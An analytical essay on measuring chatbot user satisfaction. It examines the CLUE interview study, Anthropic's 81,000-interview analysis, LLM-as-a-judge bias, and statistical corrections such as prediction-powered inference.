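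Disagreement between models helps researchers find difficult answers. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts where language models mostly agreed, but on only 60% of the texts where the models disagreed. Researchers with little time for hand-labelling could start with the answers on which models disagree. They would also need to label a random sample, because testing the categoriser only on difficult answers would make it look worse than it is.

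### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

Anthropic used three kinds of classifier, all running on Claude, in its study of 80,508 Claude users, published in March 2026. One gave each person a single main category for what they wanted from AI. Another listed all the concerns a person raised. A third rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7.

The single-category classifier could assign only one category, even when people wanted several things. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would bring them, they mentioned time with their family. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had left time to cook with their mother. This answer could count as "professional excellence", the most common category at 18.8%, or as "time freedom", at 11.1%. The ranking depends partly on whether the classifier uses the first wish or the reason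 behind it.

People could raise any number of concerns, and raised 2.3 on average. The percentages for the nine categories of wishes add up to about 99%, while those for the 13 main concerns add up to 194%. Unreliability, the most common concern at 26.7%, therefore isn't necessarily more widespread than the wish for professional excellence at 18.8%, because many more people might have mentioned professional excellence as a second wish.

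The definition of a category also affects the figure. In a separate analysis of benefits and harms, Anthropic searched the full text of the same interviews for signs that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and this time the figure was 37%.

On the attitude scale, Anthropic counted a 5 or higher as positive, which made 67% of people worldwide positive. A chart of regions shows an average of 33% for "negative sentiment". Since the two figures add up to 100%, Anthropic seems to have counted a 4, the middle of the scale, as negative in the chart.

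A second report on the interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), shows why a scale needs definitions. Claude rated how much more productive people said AI had made them from 1 to 7, where 1 means "less productive", 2 means "no change", and 3 to 7 are increasingly large gains. Claude also rated the speed of people's work from 1 to 7, but on that scale "no change" is a 4, which would be a gain on the productivity scale.

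The average productivity score was 5.1. Anthropic published example answers for several of the levels, so readers can judge whether they would have scored them the same way. It also reports that 42% of people gave no clear indication of their productivity, whereas CLUE gives no such figure for its unscorable answers. Anthropic warns that some of its categories could be wrong because Claude had to infer things the interviewer never asked about directly.

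The main article on the 81,000 interviews gives no figures for how well the classifiers matched human readers, and refers to an appendix for details of the method. A general description of the interviewing tool says that Anthropic's researchers help validate the findings, but it gives no figures either.

Anthropic did publish such figures for an earlier project, about people who turn to Claude for emotional support. Three people labelled 100 conversations, and their labels matched Claude's 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the question (*Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025).

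Those percentages don't correct for chance agreement. The 94% was agreement on whether a conversation was mainly about producing content, such as a cover letter. If people and Claude had each said yes to one conversation in ten, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa would be 0.66. With an even split between yes and no, kappa would be 0.88.

Anthropic also tested its sentiment classifier on public datasets. It correctly classified 92% of film reviews as positive or negative, but only 68% of tweets when neutral was a third option. The best published system scored 73% on the tweets. This suggests that three-way scoring, which CLUE also uses, is harder, though tweets may differ from interview answers.

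Anthropic's researchers found that most of the errors came from differences in definition. Their classifier classified the emotional tone of the words, while many of the datasets' labels recorded the writer's opinion of the subject. The same confusion could affect CLUE, because its scoring prompt doesn't specify whether to rate tone or opinion. For example, "It answered my question" has a flat tone but may come from a satisfied user.

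## What the interviews showed that the ratings did not

CLUE gave each target model five average scores, one from the explicit ratings and four derived from text. In this table of Liu and colleagues' results, the number after each ± is the standard error.

| Model | Explicit rating (1–5) | General impression (1–3) | Credibility (1–3) | Met needs (1–3) | Understanding (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
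| Llama 3 70B | 4.71 ± 0.04 | 1.80 ± 0.04 | 2.44 ± 0.09 | 2.29 ± 0.06 | 2.68 ± 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 4.69 ± 0.05 | 2.05 ± 0.04 | 2.48 ± 0.08 | 2.25 ± 0.06 | 2.65 ± 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.64 ± 0.05 | 2.02 ± 0.04 | 2.28 ± 0.08 | 2.31 ± 0.06 | 2.54 ± 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.58 ± 0.07 | 1.68 ± 0.04 | 2.30 ± 0.09 | 2.24 ± 0.06 | 2.56 ± 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.56 ± 0.06 | 2.10 ± 0.04 | 2.31 ± 0.08 | 2.35 ± 0.06 | 2.62 ± 0.05 |
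| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.38 ± 0.06 | 2.06 ± 0.03 | 2.38 ± 0.07 | 2.31 ± 0.06 | 2.58 ± 0.05 |
| Overall | 4.58 ± 0.02 | 1.97 ± 0.01 | 2.36 ± 0.03 | 2.29 ± 0.02 | 2.60 ± 0.02 |

The explicit rating has five points and the other scores have three, so the columns need a common scale. A score of x on a scale from 1 to k becomes

(x − 1) / (k − 1)

which is 0 for the worst possible score and 1 for the best. The explicit rating, for example, becomes 3.58 / 4, or 0.90.

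| Measure | Original average | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | 4.58 out of 5 | 0.90 |
| Understanding | 2.60 out of 3 | 0.80 |
| Credibility | 2.36 out of 3 | 0.68 |
| Met needs | 2.29 out of 3 | 0.65 |
| General impression | 1.97 out of 3 | 0.49 |

The gap between the explicit rating and the text-derived scores ranges from 0.10 for understanding to 0.41 for general impression. If participants' ratings had matched the general impression score, the average rating would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.58.

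Only the score for general impression fits Liu and colleagues' summary that users considered all six models mediocre. The score for understanding is closer to "good" than to "mediocre", and the other two scores are in between. The models were better at understanding requests than at meeting needs, which a single satisfaction rating can't show.

General impression is the lowest of the four text-derived scores for every model. This is odd, because a person's overall opinion usually falls between their highest and lowest opinions of the parts. Perhaps users disliked something the other three questions didn't cover, such as long-winded replies. GPT-4o's yes-or-no questions about the other three may also have contributed to the gap.

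### Ratings and words from the same person

Liu and colleagues also compared the scores person by person. They describe the rank correlations between the explicit rating and the text-derived scores as weak, so people who gave higher ratings were only slightly more positive in their answers. Many participants gave a 5, including some whose answers scored 1 or 2.

The ceiling effect partly explains this result, because the many people who gave a 5 have the same rating however much what they said in their interviews differs. Harsh scoring alone can't explain it, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a rank correlation.

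Other researchers have found much closer links between ratings and words. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, studied about 10,000 baseball fans who had rated a day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and then explained their rating. GPT-4.1 predicted each rating from the explanation alone, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual ratings.

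Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, did something similar with customer support conversations at a consumer-goods company. GPT-4.1's overall satisfaction scores had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the ratings that 385 customers had given. (The researchers in both studies work at Dimension Labs, whose text-analysis platform they used.)

The baseball study had several advantages over CLUE. About half of the fans gave a 9 or 10, but the rest were spread over nine other ratings, so there was more variation to predict. The fans also wrote a median of 351 characters, all about why they had chosen their number, while CLUE's participants wrote about ten words a round on several subjects. GPT-4.1 had to predict the fan's own rating, whereas CLUE's scorer had to score an answer without knowing what the numbers meant.

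Among CLUE's dimensions, met needs correlated most strongly with the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that usefulness still matters most to users. That is plausible, but the correlations would look the same if "Did it meet your needs?" were just the question people most often answered from their overall impression. In the customer support study, GPT-4.1's scores for different aspects of satisfaction correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, and adding them to its overall score didn't improve predictions of the customer's rating. The separate scores are far from independent, though they may still help a company find out what went wrong.

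### Which models differed

Llama's explicit rating is 0.33 points higher than R1's, with a standard error of about 0.072, so the difference is 4.6 standard errors. For a single comparison, researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Six models make 15 pairs, so one pair will often pass that test by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of comparisons, which reduces each pair's risk of passing by luck to 0.33% and raises the threshold to 2.94 standard errors.

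| Measure | Largest difference between two models | In standard errors | Pairs above 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.14 (Llama over Gemini) | 2.2 | 0 |
| Met needs | 0.11 (V3 over Claude) | 1.3 | 0 |
| Credibility | 0.20 (GPT-4o over Gemini) | 1.8 | 0 |
| General impression | 0.42 (V3 over Claude) | 7.4 | 8 |
| Explicit rating | 0.33 (Llama over R1) | 4.6 | 3 |

R1's explicit rating was significantly lower than those of Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini. The difference from Gemini is 3.3 standard errors, which would fall just short of significance if the correction covered all 75 comparisons in the table instead of 15 at a time. R1's low rating is also harder to interpret because R1 joined the study late and its reasoning was visible.

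The text-derived score for general impression separates Claude and Llama from the other four models, but not from each other. It separates more pairs of models than the explicit rating does. Liu and colleagues say their text-derived scores are not sensitive enough to tell the models apart. They are right about understanding, needs and credibility, but they underrate general impression.

These differences might be less certain than they look because some participants answered more than one general question. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so if the analysis treated them as independent, the standard errors are too small. If the true standard errors were twice as large, Claude would still be separated from the same four models, but Llama would not.

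It is harder to say why Claude and Llama scored lowest. Claude wrote the shortest replies of the six models, so complaints about wordiness probably don't explain its score. Claude's users also wrote the least in their interviews, an average of 74 words, while users of the two DeepSeek models wrote 97 and 106 and gave the warmest general impressions. People who enjoyed the chat may have had more to say about it, or the scorer may have given longer answers higher scores even when they meant the same thing as short ones.

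Claude and Llama were also the only two of the six models that the researchers ran through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. If Bedrock slowed the replies or changed their formatting, that could have given both groups of users a worse impression. But the ranking could be a coincidence, since the two Bedrock models had a one in 15 chance of taking the last two places even if the service made no difference. Llama had the highest explicit rating, which would be surprising if its service had been noticeably bad.

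### Two rankings that disagree

Llama ranked first by explicit rating but fifth by general impression, where DeepSeek-V3 ranked first.

| Model | Rank by general impression | Rank by explicit rating | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 4 |

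When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 54, so ρ is 1 − 324/210, or −0.54. The two best models by general impression are the two worst by explicit rating, which comes close to reversing the order, although GPT-4o and Gemini barely move.

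Six models are too few to conclude much from this correlation. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.54 about 30% of the time.

The other dimensions don't show a general reversal either. The ranking by understanding has a correlation of 0.49 with the ranking by explicit rating, and both put Llama first and GPT-4o second. For credibility, the correlation is 0.37. These correlations are just as uncertain, and the scores behind them don't separate any two models.

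R1's explicit rating and general impression may really disagree, since its rating is clearly lower than those of three other models and its general impression is clearly higher than those of two. This may be because its visible reasoning gave people something interesting to talk about. A comment that it was "pretty interesting to be able to see its reasoning" would score well for general impression, even if scrolling through that reasoning had made the chat less satisfying.

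### What people liked and disliked

What participants said is more informative than the scores. One was impressed that the chatbot knew about wrestlers who hadn't been in the ring for 30 years. Another asked about jokes that don't translate well, and liked that the chatbot gave examples from several cultures and connected them to theories of humour from earlier in the chat.

The table lists the main complaints and requests that Liu and colleagues report. The last column is a judgement about whether a better model or a better chat page would be more likely to help.

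| Complaint or request | Example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are too long | "the bot talks too much" | Model |
| Answers are shallow | Good points about the options, but no drawbacks | Model |
| Complex questions cause trouble | No nuanced advice | Model |
| Information is out of date | A request for live search | Mostly the page |
| There are no images | A request for pictures of the places it suggested | Mostly the page |
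| Replies are impersonal | A suggestion that the chatbot ask follow-up questions | Both |
| Reasoning is always visible | A wish to make it optional | Page |

On average, the models wrote about 230 words per round and the participants wrote 11. R1's reasoning made the imbalance worse for its users, but even Claude wrote about 15 words for every word its users wrote. Liu and colleagues note that the participants' preference for short replies contrasts with some earlier research. It also doesn't match the study's ratings in any simple way, since Llama wrote more words per round than average and still had the highest explicit rating.

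The same reply can be both too long and too shallow. For example, if a chatbot answers a question about holiday destinations by listing ten places with a sentence on each, the reply is too long for someone who wanted one suggestion, and it doesn't say enough about any of the places. One participant wanted specific examples or recent developments instead of general statements, which a developer could not learn from an average satisfaction rating.

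The requests for current information and images are weaker evidence about the models, because CLUE's page had no web search and handled only text. One participant felt the chatbot wouldn't be able to discuss the election or the Los Angeles fires, apparently without having tried. A remark like this counts against the model on meeting needs, although a search tool would probably have solved the problem.

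These requests are still useful to chatbot designers because they show that people expect a chatbot to have search and images. Many of the most popular subjects in the chats also depended on recent information. But the requests shouldn't influence a choice between the six models, since none of them had those features in the study.

Participants disagreed about visible reasoning. Some liked watching R1 work through a problem, and some asked for a chatbot to show its reasoning. Others wanted to be able to turn the display off. An average rating would hide this disagreement, because a feature that half the users love and half dislike can score the same as one nobody cares about. A button that shows or hides the reasoning would satisfy both groups without changing the model.

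Liu and colleagues don't say how many people held each opinion, so the interviews show that these opinions exist but not how common they are.

### The survey without an interviewer

Any interview study needs a comparison to show that the interviews added something. Liu and colleagues' preprint reports the same interview scores as the published version but has no such comparison. For the published version, they added the survey of 154 people who filled in a form instead of being interviewed.

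| Measure | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (1–3) | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Met needs (1–3) | 2.60 | 2.29 |
| Credibility (1–3) | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| Explicit rating (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Understanding and the explicit rating match almost exactly, but the survey scores for needs and credibility are 0.31 and 0.25 higher. Liu and colleagues take this as more evidence that people rate leniently on forms, which can hide a model's weaknesses.

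The two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The survey's standard errors aren't reported, but scores between 1 and 3 with an average of 2.60 can't have a standard deviation above 0.8. If all 154 people answered, the standard error was at most 0.065, so the difference for needs is at least 4.5 standard errors and the difference for credibility is at least 3.5.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers obtained the survey scores, and the meaning of the differences depends on which is correct. According to the survey description, participants answered closed rating questions about understanding, needs and credibility, so they chose the numbers themselves. The caption of the results table instead describes these scores as derived from text by the program, as they were for the interviews.

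The description is probably right. The caption refers to four text-derived dimensions, but the table has only three. The caption's wording also nearly matches that of the main results caption, so someone may have copied it. The three survey scores are also almost identical, as happens when people choose the same number for every question.

If participants did choose the numbers, the survey gives the study's fairest comparison of ratings and words, because both scores concern the same question and use the same three-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference is then about 0.15 for needs, 0.13 for credibility and zero for understanding, all much smaller than the 0.41 difference between the explicit rating and general impression. General impression had the lowest text-derived score, but it can't be checked this way because the survey has no score for it.

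If the caption is right instead, the same program scored both sets of answers. If it consistently scored too low, it would have lowered both sets, so the differences would have to come from the interview or the people. That would be better evidence for interviewing, since it would suggest that GPT-4o elicited criticism that a text box did not.

The survey and interview groups may not have been alike. Liu and colleagues don't report assigning people to them at random, and they don't describe the survey group's ages, target models or dates. If they ran the survey after the preprint, its participants may have come from a different set of workers. The two groups' explicit ratings matched, which is reassuring, but groups whose ratings cluster near the top of a scale can still differ in other ways.

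Many of the requests that came up in the interviews also appeared in answers to the survey's open question about improvements. Respondents asked for current information, more personal replies, better memory in long conversations, better handling of complex questions, and a more natural style. The 12 main topics in their answers did not include images, wordiness or visible reasoning, perhaps because the survey was small and had no open question about people's general impressions.

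### Do interviews reveal truer opinions?

Liu and colleagues conclude that interviews reveal users' "true opinions" better than ratings do. They argue that people differ in how leniently they rate and may not think much about the number, while an interviewer can keep asking questions until users explain what they think. They cite Wilson's handbook in support.

In another study, most of the people whom Wuttke and colleagues interviewed about migration policy felt that the AI interview captured their views better than a standard survey. In CLUE, the scores derived from text also varied more than the ratings, and a low score isn't necessarily wrong.

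But the argument assumes that probing drew out hidden criticism, and GPT-4o asked no follow-up questions in nearly half of the interviews. If the assumption is right, interviews with follow-up questions should have lower text-derived scores than those without. Liu and colleagues could check this in their data, although GPT-4o chose when to probe and may have done so more often with people who were already unhappy. A better test would probe a random half of the participants.

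The explicit ratings also fit this theory poorly. Participants usually gave them near the end of the interview, so if the questions had made them realise that the chatbot was mediocre, or had made them more willing to admit it, their ratings should have been lower than those in the survey. Both averages were 4.58. People may have rated out of habit in both cases, but then the interview did little to change that habit.

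Hong and colleagues argue that a rating and its explanation express different things, which would be another reason not to call the words the "true" opinion. In their account, people rate the whole experience, including everything that went as expected, but explain whatever stood out, which is often something that went wrong. One fan gave the day a 10 but described the game itself as a 2 because the team had lost.

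A chatbot user who gets ten useful replies and one that is too long might rate the chat a 5, then talk about the long reply in the interview because the useful ones hardly seem worth mentioning. Both answers would be honest. The complaint will be more useful to a company trying to improve the chatbot, though the rating may be a better guide to whether she will come back.

The fans were explaining a number they had just chosen, so they can't have forgotten the experience or misunderstood what the explanation was for. Even so, GPT-4.1's predictions were about one point too low on average. The difference was largest, at 1.6 points, among fans who had given a 7 or 8. In a follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) list two other possible causes: language models may give too much weight to negative words, and people may give inflated ratings to events they chose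 to attend. They say their data can't fully distinguish between the three.

A study of product reviews suggests that human readers have the same difficulty. Tanaka and Inaba (2026), in *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems*, had GPT-4 interview 100 Mechanical Turk workers about a product they had used. GPT-4 then wrote a review from each interview and predicted a rating from 1 to 5. Its ratings differed from the participants' own by an average of 0.57 points, but from those of other workers who read the reviews by only 0.12. Outside readers' ratings of ordinary Amazon reviews differed from the original customers' ratings by 0.59. People seem to know something about their own satisfaction that the written reviews don't convey.

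None of these studies found a gap as large as CLUE's, where the explicit rating and the general impression differ by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. One point on the fans' scale from 0 to 10 equals 0.10 on that scale. In the product study, the average difference, counting both overestimates and underestimates, was 0.57 points, which equals 0.14, though it might have been larger if participants hadn't seen GPT-4's rating before giving their own. A tendency to talk about what went wrong may explain some of CLUE's gap, but if that effect was about as strong as in these studies, most of the gap has another cause. Scoring errors are an obvious candidate.

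Deciding whether the interviews or the ratings are more accurate would require evidence from outside the interview. Researchers could offer participants a second task and let them keep their chatbot or switch to another, or invite them back a week later and record who returns. If people who gave a 5 but sounded lukewarm in the interview switched or failed to return as often as people who gave a 3, the interview would be the better measure. CLUE collected no such data, so its lower scores may or may not be more accurate than the ratings.

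## How categorisation errors change the results, and how to correct them

Scoring mistakes cancel out in an average if the categoriser scores some answers too high and others too low by the same amount. But on a scale from 1 to 3, a mistake on an answer that deserves a 3 can only lower its score, so satisfied users tend to look less satisfied than they are.

### Why errors lower a high average

To calculate the effect, group the answers by the score they deserve, t. Let p(t) be the share of answers in each group, and let E[assigned | t] be the average score that the categoriser gives that group. The error in the overall average is

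bias = Σ p(t) × (E[assigned | t] − t)

Suppose a categoriser scores 80% of the 1s and 80% of the 3s correctly and gives the rest a 2. It also gets some 2s wrong, scoring them 1 and 3 equally often. The table shows the results for two groups of users.

| Deserved score | Average assigned score | Error | Share among divided users | Share among satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 30% | 5% |
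| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 30% | 80% |

For the divided users, the errors cancel and the average stays at its true value of 2.00. For the satisfied users, the bias is 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.80 × 0.2 = −0.15, which lowers the average from its true value of 2.75 to 2.60.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived the same pattern for language models that judge whether answers are correct. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, the share of answers it accepts will be higher than the share that are correct when fewer than 75% are correct, and lower when more than 75% are.

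They also simulated a judge that avoided extreme scores when grading 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale. It gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when only 250 deserved one, and gave 43 a "strong accept" when 50 deserved one. The average score still stayed at 3.55, because the true scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle of the scale.

If CLUE's users were as happy as their ratings suggest, errors of this kind lowered their text-derived scores. But occasional errors would lower the average too little to explain the 1.97 for general impression. If the answers deserved an average of 2.60, like those about understanding, the bias would be −0.63. If 60% of the answers deserved a 3, 40% deserved a 2, and the categoriser scored the 2s correctly on average, it would have to score the 3s slightly more than a point too low on average. A categoriser that gave 3s only to enthusiastic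 answers could come close to that, and CLUE's scoring prompt doesn't define a 3.

### What CLUE's validation tested

Liu and colleagues conclude that users found all six models mediocre, which is a claim about the level of the scores. They validated the categoriser with rank correlation, which measures only order. The correlation of 0.77 for general impression is therefore good evidence that the categoriser generally ranked more positive answers above less positive ones, but it doesn't show that the typical answer was mediocre.

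The average difference between the human and program scores would test whether the program's scores are too high or too low overall, and the existing labels might be enough for this. If about 36 of them concern general impression and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of 0.4 would be easy to detect.

The one labelled interview in the paper is consistent with the program scoring harshly. Human annotators scored five of the winter-storm participant's answers on the three-point scale and gave every one a 3. That participant also gave an explicit rating of 4.5, which roughly agrees with the annotators' scores. However, one cheerful participant can't represent all 1,206, and the paper doesn't give the program's scores for the same answers.

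### Two checks on the published figures

CLUE's published figures are enough to test two possible errors. One is the treatment of people who had no need for the chatbot to meet. Answers about needs averaged 2.29 in the interviews and 2.60 in the survey, a gap of 0.31. Giving an answer a 1 instead of a 3 costs two points, so the share of answers that would have to lose two points is

0.31 / 2 = 0.155, or 15.5%

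Roughly 840 interviews covered needs, so that is about 130 people. Some participants, like the one who discussed the winter storm, had no problem to solve. In a survey, such a person would probably give a high rating if the chat went well, but in an interview, the categoriser could count "I didn't really need anything" as a failure.

This would also explain why there was no gap for understanding, because a chatbot can understand a user who doesn't need anything. The explanation works less well for credibility, where 12.5% of the answers would have to lose two points to produce the gap of 0.25. Perhaps some people said they hadn't checked the facts, and the categoriser classified that as distrust.

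The calculation shows only that a fairly small share of such answers would be enough. If the categoriser gave them a 2 instead of a 1, the share would have to be 31%, which is harder to believe. Anyone with the interview logs could measure the actual share by reading the answers about needs that scored a 1.

The other possible error is misfiling. About 29% of the rounds that the categoriser filed under general impression belonged elsewhere. Let g be the average score of the 71% that belonged there and m the average of the rest. Then

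0.71g + 0.29m = 1.97

If every misfiled answer got the worst score, m would be 1 and g would be (1.97 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 2.37. The score for general impression would still be well below the 2.60 for understanding. If the misfiled answers averaged 1.5, g would be 2.16. If some of them were satisfied replies to the request for a rating, m could be above 1.97, which would mean that misfiling raised the average.

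The 29% comes from a small sample, so the limit of 2.37 is approximate. Reaching 2.60 would require that the categoriser misfiled 39% of the rounds and that every misfiled answer received a 1. The 39% may be within sampling error, but a 1 for every misfiled answer is very unlikely. Misfiling alone is therefore a poor explanation, though it could add to the effect of harsh scoring.

### Franker users, a harsher scorer or leading questions

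Three things could each explain part of the gap between participants' ratings and their interview comments. People may be franker in conversation than on a rating scale, the categoriser may be too harsh, and the interviewer's questions may draw out criticism that participants wouldn't otherwise have thought worth mentioning.

Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that participants were franker in interviews. This fits the lower interview scores for needs and credibility, provided that the survey participants chose their own numbers, but it fits the explicit ratings less well, because those averaged 4.58 with or without an interviewer.

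Harsh scoring better explains the differences between dimensions. If the categoriser scored only mild praise too low, giving it less than a 3, general impression scores would have fallen the most, because people had to describe the chat in their own words, and understanding scores the least, because many people could simply say yes. Taking the same amount off every answer would have pushed the understanding scores below the survey's too, which didn't happen.

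As for leading questions, GPT-4o did ask for criticism, but mostly under improvements, which the categoriser didn't score. Those answers could lower the other scores only if the categoriser misfiled them. By the calculation above, misfiling lowered general impression by at most 0.40 points, which is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap on that scale is 0.41, so at least half of it remains after correcting for misfiling. Critical follow-up questions within a scored dimension could lower the scores a little further, but nearly half of the interviews contained no follow-ups.

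Harsh scoring is probably the main cause of the low general impression score, although no one has tested this directly. For needs and credibility, where the gap is much smaller, frankness is about as plausible an explanation as harsh scoring. Two people could resolve much of this uncertainty by scoring 120 random answers about general impressions without seeing the program's scores. If their average was close to 2, the answers really were lukewarm, and an experiment that randomly varied the wording of the questions could then separate the effects of frankness and leading questions.

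### Errors that differ between models

If the categoriser lowers every model's average by 0.4 points, the differences between models stay the same. But if it lowers one model's average by 0.5 and another's by 0.1, it shifts the difference between them by 0.4, and doing more interviews won't remove that error.

If a judge gives yes-or-no judgements and has the same error rates for two models, its errors only shrink the measured lead of one model over the other. The measured lead is the true lead multiplied by Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, plus the share of incorrect answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. With a J of 0.5, a lead of six percentage points becomes three, and the order of the models stays the same.

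*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed what happens when J differs. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and another language model judged whether they were right. MMLU-Pro has known answers, so Fiedler could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

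| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected separately for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using one correction for both models increased the error, because the formula divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the models. Separate corrections put the right model ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

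The mathematics results are closer to CLUE's situation because the two models are nearly equal. The judge's J was 0.40 for one and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, both the uncorrected verdicts and the shared correction falsely gave Qwen a clear lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and making weaker claims when that quality is low or differs between models.

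CLUE's categoriser read the users' words rather than the models' answers, so it had less opportunity to favour one model. But if it scored short replies lower than equally positive long ones, it would have favoured DeepSeek-V3, whose users wrote more than Claude's. To account for V3's whole lead in general impression, it would have to score Claude's users an average of 0.42 points lower than equally positive V3 users. That would be a large error, but Liu and colleagues report no accuracy figures by model that would rule it out.

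### Defining the scores

The simplest improvement is to define each score for the categoriser. For general impression, a prompt could define 3 as "positive, with at most a minor complaint", 2 as "mixed or indifferent" and 1 as "mostly negative". It could also include borderline examples, such as "It was fine", and offer "not applicable" for users who had no need for the model to meet. The human annotators should get the same instructions, so that differing definitions don't cause disagreement.

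*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reported that, in research on business strategy, unclear definitions shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 points and changes in context by 69 to 85 points. Errors this large and systematic can exaggerate or reverse a relationship as well as weaken it.

A team also needs to know when rewriting the prompt has stopped helping. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a test for ordered scores in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* and try it on four educational tasks. The test first separates one-step errors, such as a 2 for an answer that deserves a 3, from larger errors. Then two people who had no part in setting the correct scores rate a small sample using the same instructions as the model. If they make the same kind of error as the model, the task is probably ambiguous.

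Xu and colleagues attribute a share H / (H + M) of the model's one-step errors to the task, where H is the share of answers that people get wrong by one step and M is the same share for the model. If H is 10% and M is 30%, the task accounts for a quarter of the model's one-step errors, or 7.5 percentage points. The formula attributes the other 22.5 points to the model, and a better prompt or a better model might remove them. This is a rule of thumb, since H and M could have these values even if people and the model got entirely different answers wrong.

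In CLUE, the two annotators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, which suggests that H is small and that the program makes most of the errors. It would also be useful to separate one-step from two-step errors, because a two-step error shifts the average twice as much. A 2 for "It was good" is a one-step error, while a 1 for a user who had no need to meet may be a two-step error.

### Correcting the average with hand-labelled answers

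Even a good prompt leaves some bias, but researchers can estimate it and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. For an average, it works as follows:

1. The program scores all N answers.
2. People score a random sample of n answers without seeing the program's scores.
3. The researchers subtract the program's score from the human score for each answer in the sample, and average the differences.
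4. They add that average difference to the program's average for all N answers.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. It works even if the program is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. If the program scores every answer 0.4 too low, the average difference in the sample is 0.4, and the formula adds that amount back.

The corrected average has two sources of random error, the differences in the labelled sample and the program's scores in the full set:

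variance ≈ σ_d² / n + σ_f² / N

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-program differences, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the program's scores. The formula treats the two sets of answers as separate, so it is slightly conservative if the labelled answers are part of the full set.

Suppose the program scores one answer from each of CLUE's 1,206 sessions, people label 120 of them, σ_d is 0.6 and σ_f is 0.7. These two σ values are assumed but realistic for a three-point scale. The variance is 0.36 / 120 + 0.49 / 1,206, or about 0.0034, so the standard error is about 0.06. If people scored the sample 0.30 higher than the program did, the corrected general impression would be 2.27, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.16 to 2.38. This interval is much wider than the published 1.97 ± 0.01, whose margin leaves out the categoriser's bias.

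Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 120 labels. Using the program to score ten times as many interviews would reduce the standard error only from 0.058 to 0.055, while labelling another 120 answers would reduce it to 0.044.

The program's scores also add less than one might expect. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 as well, the average of the 120 human labels alone has a standard error of 0.064, hardly more than the corrected estimate's 0.058. When the program's scores are poor, the correction can even be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the program's scores a weight λ:

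estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (program's average for all answers − program's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The software chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. If the program's scores correlate with human scores at 0.66, the lowest figure in CLUE's validation, the best λ is about 0.66 and the standard error falls to 0.050, a modest improvement over human labels alone without requiring more of them. This calculation treats CLUE's rank correlation as an ordinary correlation.

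Correcting each model's results separately requires more than 120 labels. Dividing the 120 among six models leaves 20 each, which makes the standard error of the difference between two models about 0.20. V3's lead of 0.42 over Claude would then be only about two standard errors, too few to be significant after adjusting for 15 comparisons. With 100 labels per model, the standard error falls to 0.11, and the lead would be clearly significant if it were still 0.42 after correcting for categorisation errors.

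At half a minute per answer, a person could produce those 600 labels in about five hours. CLUE is small enough that someone could score a general answer from each of its roughly 1,080 relevant interviews in nine hours, which would make the correction unnecessary. It is more useful for larger collections such as Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, where scoring one answer from each would take about 670 hours.

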